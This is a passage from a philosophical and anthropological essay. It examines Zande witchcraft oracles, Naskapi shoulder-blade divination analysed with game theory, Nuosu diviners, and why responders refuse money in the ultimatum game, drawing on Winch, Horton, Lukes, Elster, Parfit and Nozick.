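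Azande knew that the oracle sometimes contradicted itself and that later events sometimes contradicted the oracle. Winch lists their explanations: somebody had gathered the wrong *benge*, the operator had broken a taboo, witchcraft had interfered, or the question had no straight answer, like "Have you stopped beating your wife?" *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes Evans-Pritchard's remark that Azande see as well as Europeans do that a failed prediction "calls for explanation". But they explain the failure of one mystical notion by another, so a failed oracle becomes further evidence of witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard also reported that people who doubted a batch of poison would ask it a silly question, such as whether the speaker was about to go up to the sky and spear the moon. If the fowl died, meaning yes, they knew the batch was bad.

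### One witch in the clan

Azande could also identify a witch by post-mortem. After a suspect died, his relatives could have his belly cut open and searched for witchcraft substance, in the hope of clearing the family name. Azande held that the substance passes down the male line, and a Zande clan is a group of people related through that line. If the examiners found the substance in one man, he must have inherited it from the clan's ancestor, who must have passed it to all the other men too. One positive result would therefore prove that the whole clan were witches, and by the same reasoning one negative result would clear them all. If every clan had a few results of each kind, the post-mortems would prove that all the men were witches and also that none of them were.

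When Evans-Pritchard raised the first half of this argument, Azande saw the sense of it but did not accept the conclusion. He explained that they had no theoretical interest in the subject and never had to face the problem in the situations where they talked about witches. In practice, only the close relatives of a known witch came under suspicion. A man whose dead kinsman turned out to have the substance could say the kinsman was illegitimate. Azande also thought witchcraft could stay "cool" for a man's whole life, and nobody treated such a man as a witch.

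Evans-Pritchard did not attribute any of this to low intelligence. He wrote that he knew little meteorology himself and believed that rain has natural causes because everyone in his own society did. He distinguished logical thought from scientific thought. If a man reasons that sickness comes from witchcraft, that someone is sick, and that the oracle should therefore name the witch, his thinking is logical. It is also unscientific, because his first premise is false, and Evans-Pritchard wrote that witches as the Azande conceive them cannot exist.

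### Winch's argument

Winch admired Evans-Pritchard's fieldwork but thought he had no right to that judgement. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Every way of life distinguishes the real from the unreal, and people must be able to check what they say against something independent of them.
2. How they check it depends on what they are doing. When God rebukes Job in the Bible, Job has lost sight of God's reality, but he has not made a theoretical mistake that an experiment could correct.
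3. "In accord with reality" therefore has no meaning apart from some such activity. Anyone who uses the phrase to rank science above magic has already assumed the standards of science.
4. What counts as a contradiction also depends on the point of the activity.
5. Azande consult the oracle to decide what to do. They do not treat its answers as hypotheses, and their notions of witchcraft are not a theory by which they try to understand the world as a scientist would.
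6. A European who presses these notions until they contradict each other is therefore making a category mistake, like someone who asks how much a promise weighs.

Winch supports the last two steps with a game that Wittgenstein imagined, in which the first player can always win by a simple trick that nobody has noticed. Once somebody points out the trick, the players cannot go on as before, because they were trying to win. The Azande, however, could continue unchanged after Evans-Pritchard pointed out the contradiction about inheritance, so Winch infers that they had never sought a consistent doctrine of inheritance.

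Winch also parodies a passage in which Evans-Pritchard says that Azande would turn any argument against the oracle into support for their own beliefs. In Winch's version, Europeans turn any argument for the oracle into support for science. Winch says Evans-Pritchard might accept this but would want to add that the European is right and the Zande wrong. Winch cannot see on what basis Evans-Pritchard could say so.

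This is less relativist than it sounds, because Winch thinks that people who abandon the idea of an independent reality end in paradox. He is willing to call astrology and the black Mass irrational, because they borrow their meaning from astronomy and the Christian Mass but fail the standards of both. Zande magic, by contrast, borrows nothing from European culture. According to *Synopsis of Winch*, he concludes that Europeans have no category like the Zande category of magic and must extend their understanding to make room for it.

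### Witchcraft as a theory

Robin Horton (1967), in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science*, took the opposite view of what such beliefs are for. He thought that traditional African thinkers use gods and spirits as physicists use atoms, to explain many different events by a few unseen things. Anthropologists often missed the likeness, he thought, because they knew too little about theoretical thinking in their own culture. In one of his examples, a healer who blames a disease on a spirit usually also names the quarrel or jealousy that provoked the spirit, and Horton argued that hatred and jealousy often are plausible causes of illness.

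Horton argues that traditional cultures differ from science mainly in being "closed". Their members know of no alternative theory, hold their beliefs sacred and feel anxious when something threatens those beliefs. An engineer whose bridge sags will blame the steel or the workmen before she doubts mechanics. On Horton's account, the Azande similarly blame bad poison and unclean operators when the oracle fails, but they have no other theory to turn to when the excuses accumulate.

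Evans-Pritchard's conversation with a Zande boy fits this account well. The boy had knocked his foot against a stump in the path, the cut had festered, and he blamed witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard told him that he had been careless and that the stump had grown there naturally. The boy agreed about the stump, but said he had been watching for stumps, as every Zande does, and would have seen this one if nobody had bewitched him. He added that cuts usually heal quickly, and this one had not. These were reasons for thinking Evans-Pritchard's explanation insufficient, and the boy would not have needed them if he had spoken of witchcraft only to express his feelings about a sore foot.

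Horton's account fits less well with the questions that Azande never asked, since people with a theory about *benge* might have been curious about them. Evans-Pritchard wondered what would happen if somebody gave the poison to a fowl without addressing it, or gave more to a fowl that had recovered. He found that Azande did not know, were not interested, and would not waste good poison on finding out.

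### Universal standards and unlimited charity

Lukes agreed with Winch that some standards of rationality depend on context, but argued that truth, in the sense of correspondence to reality, and basic logic are universal. If the members of a society did not see that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, they could not argue or pass on information, and no outsider could learn their language. They must also make successful predictions to survive, which would be impossible if there were no independent events to predict.

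Context-dependent standards determine, for example, what counts as a good reason for a belief and which beliefs are compatible. Lukes's example comes from the Nuer of South Sudan, who say that a twin is a bird. They know that twins are human beings, but they associate both twins and birds with Spirit. By the standards of their religion the statement is true, although no observation could confirm or refute it. Lukes thinks that an observer needs both context-dependent standards and standards of truth and logic for every belief. She uses the first to understand what point the belief has for the people who hold it and the second to find where it goes wrong. Until she knows where it goes wrong, she cannot ask how it has escaped criticism.

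The poison oracle is good evidence for Lukes's view. Nobody would reverse the question for a second fowl unless he thought that yes and no could not both be true. Winch notices these precautions against contradiction and accepts that every society must demand some kind of consistency, but he replies that this demand does not settle what counts as consistent in a particular society. Lukes answers that social life affects what people say, but not whether their statements contradict each other. *Azande Logic Versus Western Logic?* (1988) supports Lukes, describing Zande reasoning as "impeccably Aristotelian" in reply to the sociologist David Bloor, who had used the Azande as an example of people with a different logic.

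In 1962, two years before Winch's essay, the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner made a different complaint, which Lukes quotes. It concerns any interpreter who extends the principle of charity to everything a people believes. Such an interpreter may think he has discovered that no society holds absurd beliefs, when his method guaranteed that result. He will also miss what Gellner called "the social role of absurdity". Gellner invented the word "bobility" to show how a muddled idea can be useful to somebody. In his example, people apply the word to anyone who is brave and generous, and also to anyone who holds a certain office. Office-holders then get credit for virtues they may not have, which would stop if everyone kept the two meanings apart.

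### What would show that Winch was wrong

Azande checked the oracle's answers on a second fowl, explained predictions that failed, and asked a suspect batch of poison about spearing the moon. They would have had no reason to do these things if Winch were right that they did not treat the answers as claims that might be false. We would then expect them not to mind much whether an answer turned out to be true, as long as they had obtained it properly. But the man who asked about Ndoruma took the answer as a fact about Ndoruma, and Azande distrusted poison that gave answers they knew to be false. Winch is right that they rarely tested the oracle's advice, because a man who has heard that a journey is dangerous stays at home and never learns whether it was. That explains why they seldom caught the oracle in an error, but it doesn't show that they were indifferent to error.

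Later in his essay, Winch suggests that Zande rites express "an attitude to contingencies", an acceptance that life is subject to chance, whereas Europeans see the rites as an attempt to control it. *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006) disputes this and criticises philosophers of religion for not recognising how secular such a society can be. Winch's suggestion is close to Beattie's symbolic reading of magic. It may fit a rite for the crops but not the poison oracle, because a man who asks who is bewitching him wants a name.

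Winch does better on inheritance. When Evans-Pritchard showed the Azande the problem, they neither revised the doctrine nor worried about it, which suggests that they did not want a consistent theory of witchcraft. But they did not treat the inference as a foreigner's mistake. Relatives who had a corpse opened to clear the family name were reasoning from one man's belly to the rest of the family's. A man who said that his kinsman was illegitimate was blocking the same inference, which he had no need to do unless he took it seriously. Azande apparently drew the conclusion for close relatives, whose reputations depended on it, but did not extend it to the whole clan.

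*Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (2011) seeks an alternative to both giving the Azande a logic of their own and calling them irrational. It uses a formal method in which a relation can hold for some pairs, fail for others and remain undetermined for the rest. If "shares witchcraft with" holds between father and son but is undetermined between distant clansmen, the Azande face no contradiction until someone insists on settling the undetermined cases. On this account, they can have an unfinished theory of witchcraft, which would explain the lack of interest Winch noticed without his conclusion that they had no theory.

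Gellner's charge also applies to the way Winch argues. If the Azande had revised their doctrine when they heard the objection, an interpreter could have praised their logic. They did not revise it, and Winch says that it was never a theory. Either response would have left them looking rational. Winch allows that some magical beliefs may be irrational, but he does not say what Azande behaviour would show that their belief in witches was one of them.

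Dennis and Rooke defend Winch by arguing that an anthropologist can learn how a people live without asking whether their beliefs agree with science, and that asking only gets in her way. This is true when she is describing how a man consults the oracle. But Evans-Pritchard listed twenty-two reasons why Azande do not see that their magic is futile, and a reader who did not know that it is futile would not understand the purpose of the list.

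### A household run by the oracle

Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of poison for his household and neighbours, and they all used it to make decisions. In a passage that Dennis and Rooke quote, he called this "as satisfactory a way of running my home and affairs as any other". He added that for Azande it was the only satisfactory way, because no other kind of argument wholly convinced and silenced them. He did not believe in witches, so the arrangement evidently worked for him even though he thought its premises were false.

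Running a household by the oracle would work about as well if the answers were random. Suppose that one journey in ten goes badly and that the oracle forbids half of all journeys at random. A man who travels only when the answer is yes will still travel safely nine times out of ten. The oracle will seem to be right 90% of the time, although his journeys would have been just as safe without it. He also gets a decision that his neighbours will accept, and most household decisions do not have one right answer that he would regret missing. The success of Evans-Pritchard's household is evidence that Azande were not foolish to live this way, but not that *benge* can detect witches. A man whom the oracle named as a witch might also have found it less satisfactory.

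The vengeance system worked partly because people did not compare the oracle's verdicts. When a Zande died, his relatives made magic to kill the witch responsible. Sooner or later somebody else in the neighbourhood died, and the oracle confirmed that the magic had killed him. His relatives then made magic to avenge him in turn. Evans-Pritchard remarked that everyone had the satisfaction of avenging his kin and nobody was worse off. But the first family believed the second man was a guilty witch, while his own family believed he was an innocent victim. If the two families had compared verdicts, at least one would have had to doubt that its revenge was justified. According to *Spiders In and Out of Court*, people could appeal from one oracle to another, up to the king's own, and only the king and the princes who governed his provinces knew of the contradictions.

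## Hunting by cracked bones: a function the hunters did not state

Evans-Pritchard's household managed well on the advice of an oracle whose answers were effectively random. In 1957 the American sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore went further and proposed that some hunters benefited from an oracle because its answers were random. His example was the Naskapi, who hunted caribou in the interior of the Labrador peninsula and decided where to hunt by reading the cracks in a heated shoulder blade. They believed the cracks showed where the game was. Moore disagreed, but thought that following the cracks might still have made the hunters harder for the game to avoid.

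### Reading a shoulder blade

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, Hong's co-author, describes the procedure in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), and the blog Machinamenta (2019) reproduces the passage. The hunters held a caribou's shoulder blade over hot coals until cracks and burnt spots formed. Then they held it in a position they had agreed on beforehand and read the marks as a kind of map. Anthropologists call the practice scapulimancy.

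The classic account is *Naskapi* (1935) by Frank Speck, an anthropologist who worked with the Naskapi and their southern neighbours, the Montagnais. Most descendants of both peoples now call themselves Innu. According to Speck, a hunter often dreamed of game first, then used a bone to find out where the dream had taken place. Hunters relied on the caribou shoulder blade mainly when food was short and they did not know where to look.

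People also asked about many things besides caribou. The Field Museum's *shoulder blade*, a catalogue record for a bone that Speck collected, records that the Montagnais of Lake St. John consulted oracles about where and when to hunt, the weather, illness and personal matters. They also burned the bones of beaver and hare. The Field Museum's *beaver pelvis* describes a method, using touch instead of fire, that a hunter could use to learn how his next hunt would turn out. In August 1938 Speck visited Mackosi'kwe, a diviner on the Maniwaki reserve in Quebec, who scorched shoulder blades to foresee hunting and travel. According to *Mackosi’kwe’s Baskets*, she used one to foretell his journey home.

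### Two hunting grounds

Moore's proposal in his article *Divination: A New Perspective* relies on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses.

Suppose there are two hunting grounds, one east and one west. The caribou are at one of them, and the hunter succeeds only if he goes to the same one. He goes east with probability *p*, and the caribou are in the east with probability *q*. If neither the hunter nor the caribou know where the other will go that day, his chance of success is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

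A hunter who always goes east has *p* = 1, so his chance of success is *q*, which caribou can reduce to zero by learning to stay in the west. More complicated habits, such as alternating between the grounds or returning to the place of the last kill, are no safer, because caribou that have learned the habit can always be on the other ground. But if the hunter tosses a fair coin, *p* = ½, and his chance is ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½, whatever the caribou do. No other value of *p* guarantees him as much. If *p* is above one half, the caribou can reduce his chance to 1 − *p* by staying in the west, and if it is below one half, they can reduce his chance to *p* by staying in the east.

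| How the hunter chooses | Success if the caribou are always in the west | Success if they are in the east half the time | Success if they are in the east 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always east | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| East with probability 70% | 30% | 50% | 62% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column shows the case where the caribou prefer the east because the lichen is better there, and take no notice of the hunter. He then loses 30 percentage points by choosing at random. Random choice protects a hunter against animals that learn, but if his prey does not learn, he would do better to go where the caribou usually are.

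Moore thought a bone was useful because people find it hard to behave randomly on purpose. They fall into patterns without noticing, and a hunter who has just killed a caribou in one valley will be tempted to go back there. Henrich accepts this argument. Nautilus' *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* reports his point that Naskapi hunters did not return to the place of the last kill, although many people would call returning common sense. A hunter who trusts the bone will sometimes go where he would never have thought of going.

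But the calculation assumes that the two grounds are equally good. Suppose the hunter kills a caribou 90% of the time if he meets the herd in the east, where the ground is open, but only 30% of the time in the west. A fair coin now guarantees him only a 15% chance of a kill, because the caribou can stay in the west. His best guarantee is 22.5%, which he gets by going east one time in four. He goes east less often because caribou that avoid hunters will avoid the ground where they are easiest to kill. The cracks would give him this guarantee only if they sent him east one time in four, and nothing in the procedure makes them do so.

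### Caribou, cracks and hungry hunters

Anthropologists reprinted Moore's article and discussed it in introductory textbooks. Barrett and Doughty (1999) still called it a classic in *Magic, Innovation and Decision Making*, published in a journal about innovation in government. Vollweiler and Sanchez (1983), in *Divination*, attacked nearly every part of Moore's article, arguing that the hunters did not randomise their behaviour, that caribou numbers did not rise and fall with human hunting, and that people did not keep up scapulimancy because it gave them an ecological advantage.

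Henrich says only that the cracks were "(probably)" random with respect to where the game was. They depended on details of the bone, the fire and the air temperature that nobody could control. But the hunters also needed the cracks to vary from one occasion to the next, which is less certain. Shoulder blades from the same species have much the same shape, a thick ridge with thin bone on either side, so heat in the same place could produce similar cracks every time. Diviners in ancient China carved hollows in the bones they used and got cracks of a standard form. If Naskapi blades cracked in similar ways, hunters who always held them in the same position would keep going in the same direction, which caribou could learn to avoid.

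Even if the cracks varied, someone still had to interpret them. Vollweiler and Sanchez argue that people steer divination by personal choice, openly or without admitting it, and that no society is known to have used such a device to randomise its search for food. A hunter who had dreamed of caribou by a certain lake could easily see the lake in a burnt spot. This may have helped the hunt, because an experienced man bases his guess on tracks, snow and the time of year. But it would bring back the hunter's own habits, which the bone was supposed to remove.

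Caribou behaviour is also a problem for Moore's argument. Caribou avoid predators, and some biologists think they choose their seasonal ranges more for safety than for food. But a herd can move a long way to escape wolves without learning which valley one band of hunters prefers. Biologists who studied the George River herd, which lives in Naskapi country, attributed its long rises and falls mainly to food, as long as people hunted it lightly. Random hunting therefore probably did not protect the herd as a whole from overhunting. This is less damaging to Moore's main argument, which was about where the animals went, because a herd can avoid a place without shrinking.

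The timing of the consultations gives Moore some support. If hunters consulted the bones mainly when food was short, they did so after their usual grounds had failed, when habit was most likely to be at fault. They also had little to lose, because a hunter who has no idea where the caribou are does no worse by choosing at random. But hungry hunters who believed that bones reveal the location of game would have consulted them at the same times.

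Using the bones only occasionally would also give weak protection. Suppose a hunter goes east out of habit on four trips out of five and lets a truly random bone decide the fifth. He will go east 90% of the time, so if the caribou stay in the west, his chance of success is only 10%.

Hunters could also use better methods than chance. René Gadacz describes a Montagnais winter party that the Jesuit missionary Paul Le Jeune accompanied in the 1630s. The party grew from 19 people to 45, and a month later one group left to spread the hunters over a wider area. Gadacz explains this as a response to low and late snowfall, which made stalking difficult. In the two-ground example, a band that splits into smaller parties and sends one to each ground will find the caribou every time without using a bone, however well the caribou know its habits.

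Moore could not test his proposal directly because he had no record, for each hunting trip, of the direction the reading gave, where the hunters went and what they killed. His article shows that a random oracle could have helped hunters under certain conditions, but Speck's account does not show that the Naskapi met those conditions.

### What a functional explanation needs

Even if scapulimancy did make hunting less predictable, and the Naskapi ate better as a result, this would not explain why they practised it. The benefit would be a latent function in Merton's sense, so it could not be their reason for heating a bone. It would have to keep the practice going in some other way.

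In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster gave five conditions that such an explanation must meet.

| Condition | The cracked bones |
|---|---|
| The practice has the effect in question | Doubtful, because hunters may have steered the readings |
| The effect benefits the group | Only if caribou learned to avoid predictable hunters |
| The people who carry on the practice do not intend the effect | Probably true, because they were trying to find out where the game was |
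| The group does not recognise the effect, or does not see that the practice causes it | Probably true |
| The effect maintains the practice through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group | No evidence |

Elster thought social scientists usually left out the feedback loop. Biologists can often assume one, because animals with a useful trait tend to leave more offspring, which inherit the trait. There is no general guarantee that a useful custom has such a loop. The opening example does have one, because shopkeepers who stayed indoors went out of business.

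A similar process could have happened in Labrador. If some bands read bones and others did not, the readers would have been harder for caribou to predict. They would have killed more caribou and had more surviving children, who learned the practice from them. Or their neighbours might have seen how well they ate and copied them. Henrich argues that cultural evolution can produce complex and useful practices in this way without anyone designing or understanding them.

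Copying would be unreliable unless the benefit was large. If bands that read bones succeeded on 50% of their hunts and other bands on 45%, a statistician would need records of about 1,560 hunts by each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Differences in survival could matter without anyone noticing them, but only if some bands did not read bones and did worse. Neither Moore nor Henrich has evidence of such bands. Vollweiler and Sanchez object that Moore's argument is teleological, meaning that it treats a good result as if it could produce its own cause. A feedback loop would answer this objection, because success in earlier hunts would lead people to read bones before later ones.

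The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Elster was asking for too much. Cohen had defended Marx's functional explanations in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), and he argued that we can have good reason to believe that something exists because of its effects before we know how the effects bring it about. Naturalists before Darwin were right to think that animals have many of their features because those features are useful, although they did not know about natural selection. Cohen accepted that there must be some mechanism, but he thought an investigator could compare cases before finding it. If a practice regularly appears where it would have a certain effect, and not where it wouldn't, that is evidence that it appears because it would have that effect.

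Elster replied that such a pattern could have another cause. Hunger, for example, might make people both consult oracles and hunt the same ground too often. Oracles would then appear where randomness was useful, even if its usefulness had nothing to do with why people consulted them.

Cohen was surely right about the naturalists, and his argument is a fair defence of anyone who has the comparative evidence, but Moore did not have it. If people read bones because it randomises their hunting, scapulimancy should be most common among people whose prey can learn their habits, and rare where unpredictability has no value. But Mackosi'kwe read bones about travel, and a traveller gains nothing from a random forecast of his journey. The Montagnais also consulted oracles about the weather, which does not adapt to forecasts. Vollweiler and Sanchez searched across cultures and found no examples of the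 pattern Moore needed. On present evidence, Moore's proposal therefore fails Cohen's test as well as Elster's.

A different functional explanation may do better. Hong (2025), in *Divination*, describes the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's suggestion that people trust a method of divination when nobody with an interest in the answer seems to control it. Burnt bones fit well, since nobody seems to control how they crack. If people prefer methods whose results look beyond human control, many of the surviving methods will give roughly random results, whether or not randomness helps anyone to hunt. The feedback in this explanation is easy to identify, because people keep and pass on the methods they trust.

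### How the Nuosu check their diviners

The Nuosu, a people of over two million in the mountains of southwest China, read cracks in shoulder blades today. The diviner places a small ball of dried grass powder on a sheep's shoulder blade, lights it with a cigarette end and examines the cracks on the other side. The usual question is whether a certain animal will satisfy the ghost that is making someone ill. Hong and Henrich report on fieldwork in Meigu county between 2019 and 2022 in the same study that discusses the rainmaker anecdote. According to an earlier estimate, more than one man in ten there was a *bimo*, a literate ritual specialist who also divines. The *suni*, who can be men or women, work in trance with the help of spirits.

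Most Nuosu who fall ill go to an egg diviner first. The diviner rubs an egg over the patient's body, breaks it into a bowl of water and reads the bubbles to find out which dead relative is responsible. The client cannot check the ghost's name, so the diviner often also describes the patient's symptoms, which the client can check. In 17 of the 23 sessions Hong and Henrich recorded, the diviner described symptoms, making about two statements each time. Clients agreed with 46% of these statements on average. In 10 of the 12 sessions held for money, the diviner also described the client's family or home, and clients accepted about 55% of those statements.

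This is enough to impress people. If a diviner makes two independent statements and each has a 46% chance of being right, there is a 71% chance that at least one will be. Many of the statements were about common things, such as headaches or a death in the family, and diviners could reinterpret a statement that a client denied. If a client said they had not lost a young child, for example, the diviner could reply that a child lost before birth counted too. The agreement rates may also be too high, because some clients will not contradict a diviner in front of onlookers.

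Clients know about these tricks. A 24-year-old man told the researchers that anyone could guess that a house contains red clothes or a person sometimes has headaches. He wondered whether diviners shared their tricks or had come to believe in them themselves. People who doubt a diagnosis consult another diviner and follow the one who describes the symptoms best. Some tell the diviner not to hide bad news. Clients also have money at stake, since a chicken or piglet costs 20 to 60 dollars and a sheep or goat can cost 500. Diviners are cautious about recommending the expensive animals because the patient may not recover.

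The Nuosu also guard against deliberate choice. To get a yes-or-no answer from a twig, a person carves curls of wood along it, cuts two of them away and counts those that remain in each section. People understand that the method fails if the diviner chooses the cuts to get the answer he wants. They ask the same question several times, using a twig or a shoulder blade, until the answers agree. This protects them less than it seems to, because two random yes-or-no answers agree half the time.

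Diviners take the greatest trouble to look honest when they search for *xiguxiji*, the cremated remains of dead relatives. The Nuosu believe that these remains can return to a house, hide under the floor and make the family ill. The diviner shows where to dig by throwing a knife or bowl, or by pointing with a long stick. Many diviners say they keep their distance so that nobody can accuse them of planting a tooth or a piece of bone. They also leave the family and neighbours to sift the earth. Some families now use electric drills to break through the concrete floors of modern houses, and some pour the rubble into water so that any charcoal floats. They usually find charcoal, but they know this is to be expected where people used to cook over open fires, so a diviner who locates actual human remains impresses them more.

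### Does accuracy matter?

Some anthropologists deny that divination is an attempt to get accurate information. Martin Holbraad, who studied diviners in Cuba, argues that if divination is a technique for learning about the world, it is "an astonishingly bad one", so anthropologists should look for a better interpretation. On his account, a diviner's statement changes the client's situation rather than describing existing facts, so the client cannot sensibly ask whether it is false.

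This account does not fit the Nuosu who ask for a second opinion, or the diviners who stay away from the sifting. If a diagnosis could not be false, one diviner would be as good as another and there would be no point in planting a tooth. Holbraad's argument also has a weakness that Gellner saw in unlimited charity. Holbraad infers from the fact that divination does not work that its users cannot be relying on it to work, but people often rely on methods that fail.

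Another interpretation, that people consult diviners for comfort, seems to explain only some cases. Hong and Henrich accept that divination is sometimes comforting, for example when the ghost turns out to be a minor one that wants only a chicken. But some of their Nuosu friends avoided diviners for fear of a bad diagnosis, much as other people avoid medical tests. Some commercial diviners also tell clients, without being asked, the age at which they will die.

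Hong retells a similar case from the Gisu of East Africa, in which a schoolboy consulted a diviner about an illness. The diviner suggested ancestral powers, then ghosts, then witchcraft by a woman related to the boy as "mother", and listed several common names. The boy rejected every suggestion. He later admitted that he had suspected witchcraft and that one of the names was possible, but he had wanted the diviner to tell him without help.

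The Nuosu do not demand accuracy of every rite. They hold regular ceremonies to protect their homes from spirits and spells, and it is often unclear whether the ceremonies have worked. Some people say that the ceremonies bring the family together, so for them this function is no longer latent. The evidence from Meigu is strongest for the diagnosis of illness, where the question is urgent and some of the diviner's statements are easy to check. It cannot show how Naskapi hunters regarded divination with bones, although a hunter with a hungry family also had good reason to care whether the answer was right.

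None of this by itself rules out a latent function. Elster's conditions require that the participants not intend the benefit, and clients who want an accurate diagnosis intend something else. Hong and Henrich explicitly allow for effects on the group, such as cohesion or political power, but many of these, like the social benefits of a rain rite, depend on belief. Reading a bone could settle an argument about where to hunt and spare the losers the embarrassment of giving way to a rival, but only if the hunters thought the reading was worth having.

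Moore's proposal depends on belief in the same way. A random direction protects a hunter only if he follows it even when his own judgement favours another, and he has little reason to do that unless he thinks the bone is a better guide. If he had believed the cracks were random, he would probably have gone back to the valley where he last killed a caribou.

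## Refusing free money: policy, expression or anger in the ultimatum game

Moore's hunters could benefit from the bones only if they were mistaken about them, but people turn down money in the ultimatum game without being mistaken about anything obvious. An experimenter gives one player, the proposer, a sum such as 10 coins, and the proposer offers a share of it to a stranger, the responder. If the responder accepts, they both get their shares, and if she refuses, they both get nothing. Both know the rules and the sum. A responder who wants only money should accept a single coin, because the alternative is nothing, and a proposer who expects this should offer her one.

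*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment, which used sums of up to 10 German marks. The economist Armin Falk summarises the results in his lecture slides (*Experimental and behavioral economics*). Seven of the 21 proposers offered half, and the average offer was 37%. When the players returned a week later, only two proposers offered half, the average fell to 32%, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

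Later experiments found the same pattern, although summaries differ on the threshold. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) report in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* that in many of these experiments, around half of responders refuse offers below 30%. *The Social Power of Regret* says that offers below 20% are more likely to be refused than accepted. Who made the offer also matters to responders. They refuse much less often when they think they are playing against a computer, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*.

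### Ten rounds and one round

On the policy reading, a refusal loses money now but follows a rule that makes money over many offers. Suppose the same two people play ten rounds, splitting 10 coins in each, and the proposer begins by offering 1. If the responder accepts 1 every time, she ends up with 10 coins. If she refuses twice and he then raises his offer to 4, she gets 4 coins in each of the remaining eight rounds, or 32 in total. Even if he raised it only after seven refusals, she would get 12 coins from the last three rounds, which is still more than 10.

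This only works if he expects her to keep refusing. In round ten she has no later offer to improve, so if she cares only about money, she will accept 1 coin. If he knows this, refusing in round nine cannot raise his last offer, so she has no reason to refuse then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But the argument assumes he is certain that she cares only about money. In lectures from 1991, the philosopher Robert Nozick discusses a related result by David Kreps and three other economists (Nozick 2024, in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*). In some repeated games, a small doubt about whether the other player is purely selfish can make it worth cooperating at first. Similarly, if the proposer thinks the responder might really be stubborn, she has a reason to act stubborn.

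None of this applies to a single anonymous round. A responder who refuses 1 coin loses it and has no later round in which to get a better offer. Buskens and his colleagues created nearly the same conditions over 48 rounds. They paired players at random and anonymously in every round, and proposers learned nothing about the results until the end, when they saw only their total points. A refusal therefore could not teach a proposer anything during the game or earn a responder a reputation. Responders still refused a third of the offers that gave them 20% in the ultimatum game.

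### A disposition that pays

A defender of the policy reading can reply that the responder benefits from being the kind of person who refuses, even though this particular refusal loses her money. Suppose proposers offer 4 coins to anyone they recognise as a refuser and 1 coin to everyone else. A responder who accepts every offer gets 1 coin, while one who refuses low offers gets 4 if the proposer recognises her and nothing if he doesn't. If he recognises her with probability *t*, she can expect 4*t* coins, so being a refuser earns her more on average whenever *t* is more than a quarter.

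Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives an extreme example, which he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber tells a man to open his safe, or he will start shooting the man's children. Handing over the gold may not save the family, because the robber might still kill them all to stop them identifying his car. The man drinks a drug that makes him briefly irrational. He reels about the room telling the robber to go ahead and kill the children, and when the robber tortures him, he complains of the agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only run away.

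Parfit thinks the man was rational to take the drug, even though it made him act irrationally and he might have hurt somebody. But Parfit denies that an act must be rational if it comes from a motive that it was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose. The man's motives fit that description until the robber leaves, yet asking for more torture is still crazy. Parfit calls such cases rational irrationality.

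His other example, a writer called Kate, is closer to the responder because Kate needs no drug. Her strongest desire is to write the best books she can, so she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She believes that this is worse for her and therefore irrational. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and her life would go worse overall. She can admit that working late tonight is irrational and still have no reason to wish she were different. A responder with a useful temper could likewise admit that refusing one coin from a stranger is irrational and have no reason to wish for a different temper.

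The philosopher David Gauthier thought that acts of this kind could themselves be rational. As Darwall (2022) explains, Gauthier studied prisoner's dilemmas, in which each person does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. People who are disposed to keep mutually beneficial agreements often do better in them, because others will make agreements with them. Gauthier concluded that a theory telling people to keep such agreements is both useful to believe and the correct theory of rational conduct.

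Parfit objects that self-interest cannot justify this conclusion. If it is always irrational to do what is worse for oneself, then keeping a costly promise is irrational, however useful it may be to believe it rational. If it isn't always irrational, the theory of self-interest is false, and nothing follows from its recommending that belief. Parfit (2001) again argues against Gauthier that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

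Parfit's logic is sound, but his dispute with Gauthier matters less for explaining a refusal than for judging whether it is rational. Both could say that the responder refuses because of a disposition that usually benefits her. Gauthier's theory, as Darwall describes it, would not even justify her refusal, because she has made no agreement with the proposer, and the theory requires people to maximise their own utility outside such agreements.

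A proposer in an anonymous game cannot recognise a refuser, but he may know how common refusers are. If he offers 2 coins out of 10 and a share *r* of responders refuse, he will get 8(1 − *r*) on average. An equal split that everyone accepts gets him 5, so the low offer earns him less when *r* is above 37.5%. Buskens and his colleagues found a refusal rate of 33.3% in the ultimatum game, which means a low offer there earned the proposer about 53% of the sum on average. A slightly higher refusal rate would have made an equal split more profitable. That would help every responder, including those who accept anything, but each refuser would lose the money she turned down, so a selfish responder would leave the refusing to others.

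### What a refusal can stand for

Nozick thought that an act could also have value because of what it stands for. He began with personal rules. Someone who adopts the rule "never eat snacks between meals" makes one snack stand for all the snacks the rule forbids, so she weighs the effects of eating them all against the pleasure of eating this one. Breaking the rule once gives her a reason to expect that she will break it again, though it does not force her to.

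An act can also stand for something other than more acts of the same kind. Nozick's examples include people who accept terrible consequences to avoid losing face and people who fight duels to maintain their honour. He calls the value an act gets from what it stands for its symbolic utility. If an agent does not value an act for its own sake but keeps performing it despite strong evidence that it lacks the effect he claims for it, that is one sign that the act has symbolic utility. Nozick suggests that some drug laws survive because of their symbolic utility.

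Nozick used Newcomb's problem to see how symbolic utility could fit into a theory of choice. A predictor who is almost always right has put either a million dollars or nothing in a closed box. A player may take this box alone or with another box that contains $1,000. The predictor put in the million only if he predicted that the player would take the closed box alone. Taking it alone is therefore good evidence that the million is there. But the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking both boxes gets the player $1,000 more either way. Nozick noticed that few people who take both boxes would still do so for an extra $1, and that people who take one box become uneasy if the other contains $900,000. He inferred that people give some weight to both arguments, and he thought they were right to do so.

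He therefore defined the decision value of an act as a weighted sum:

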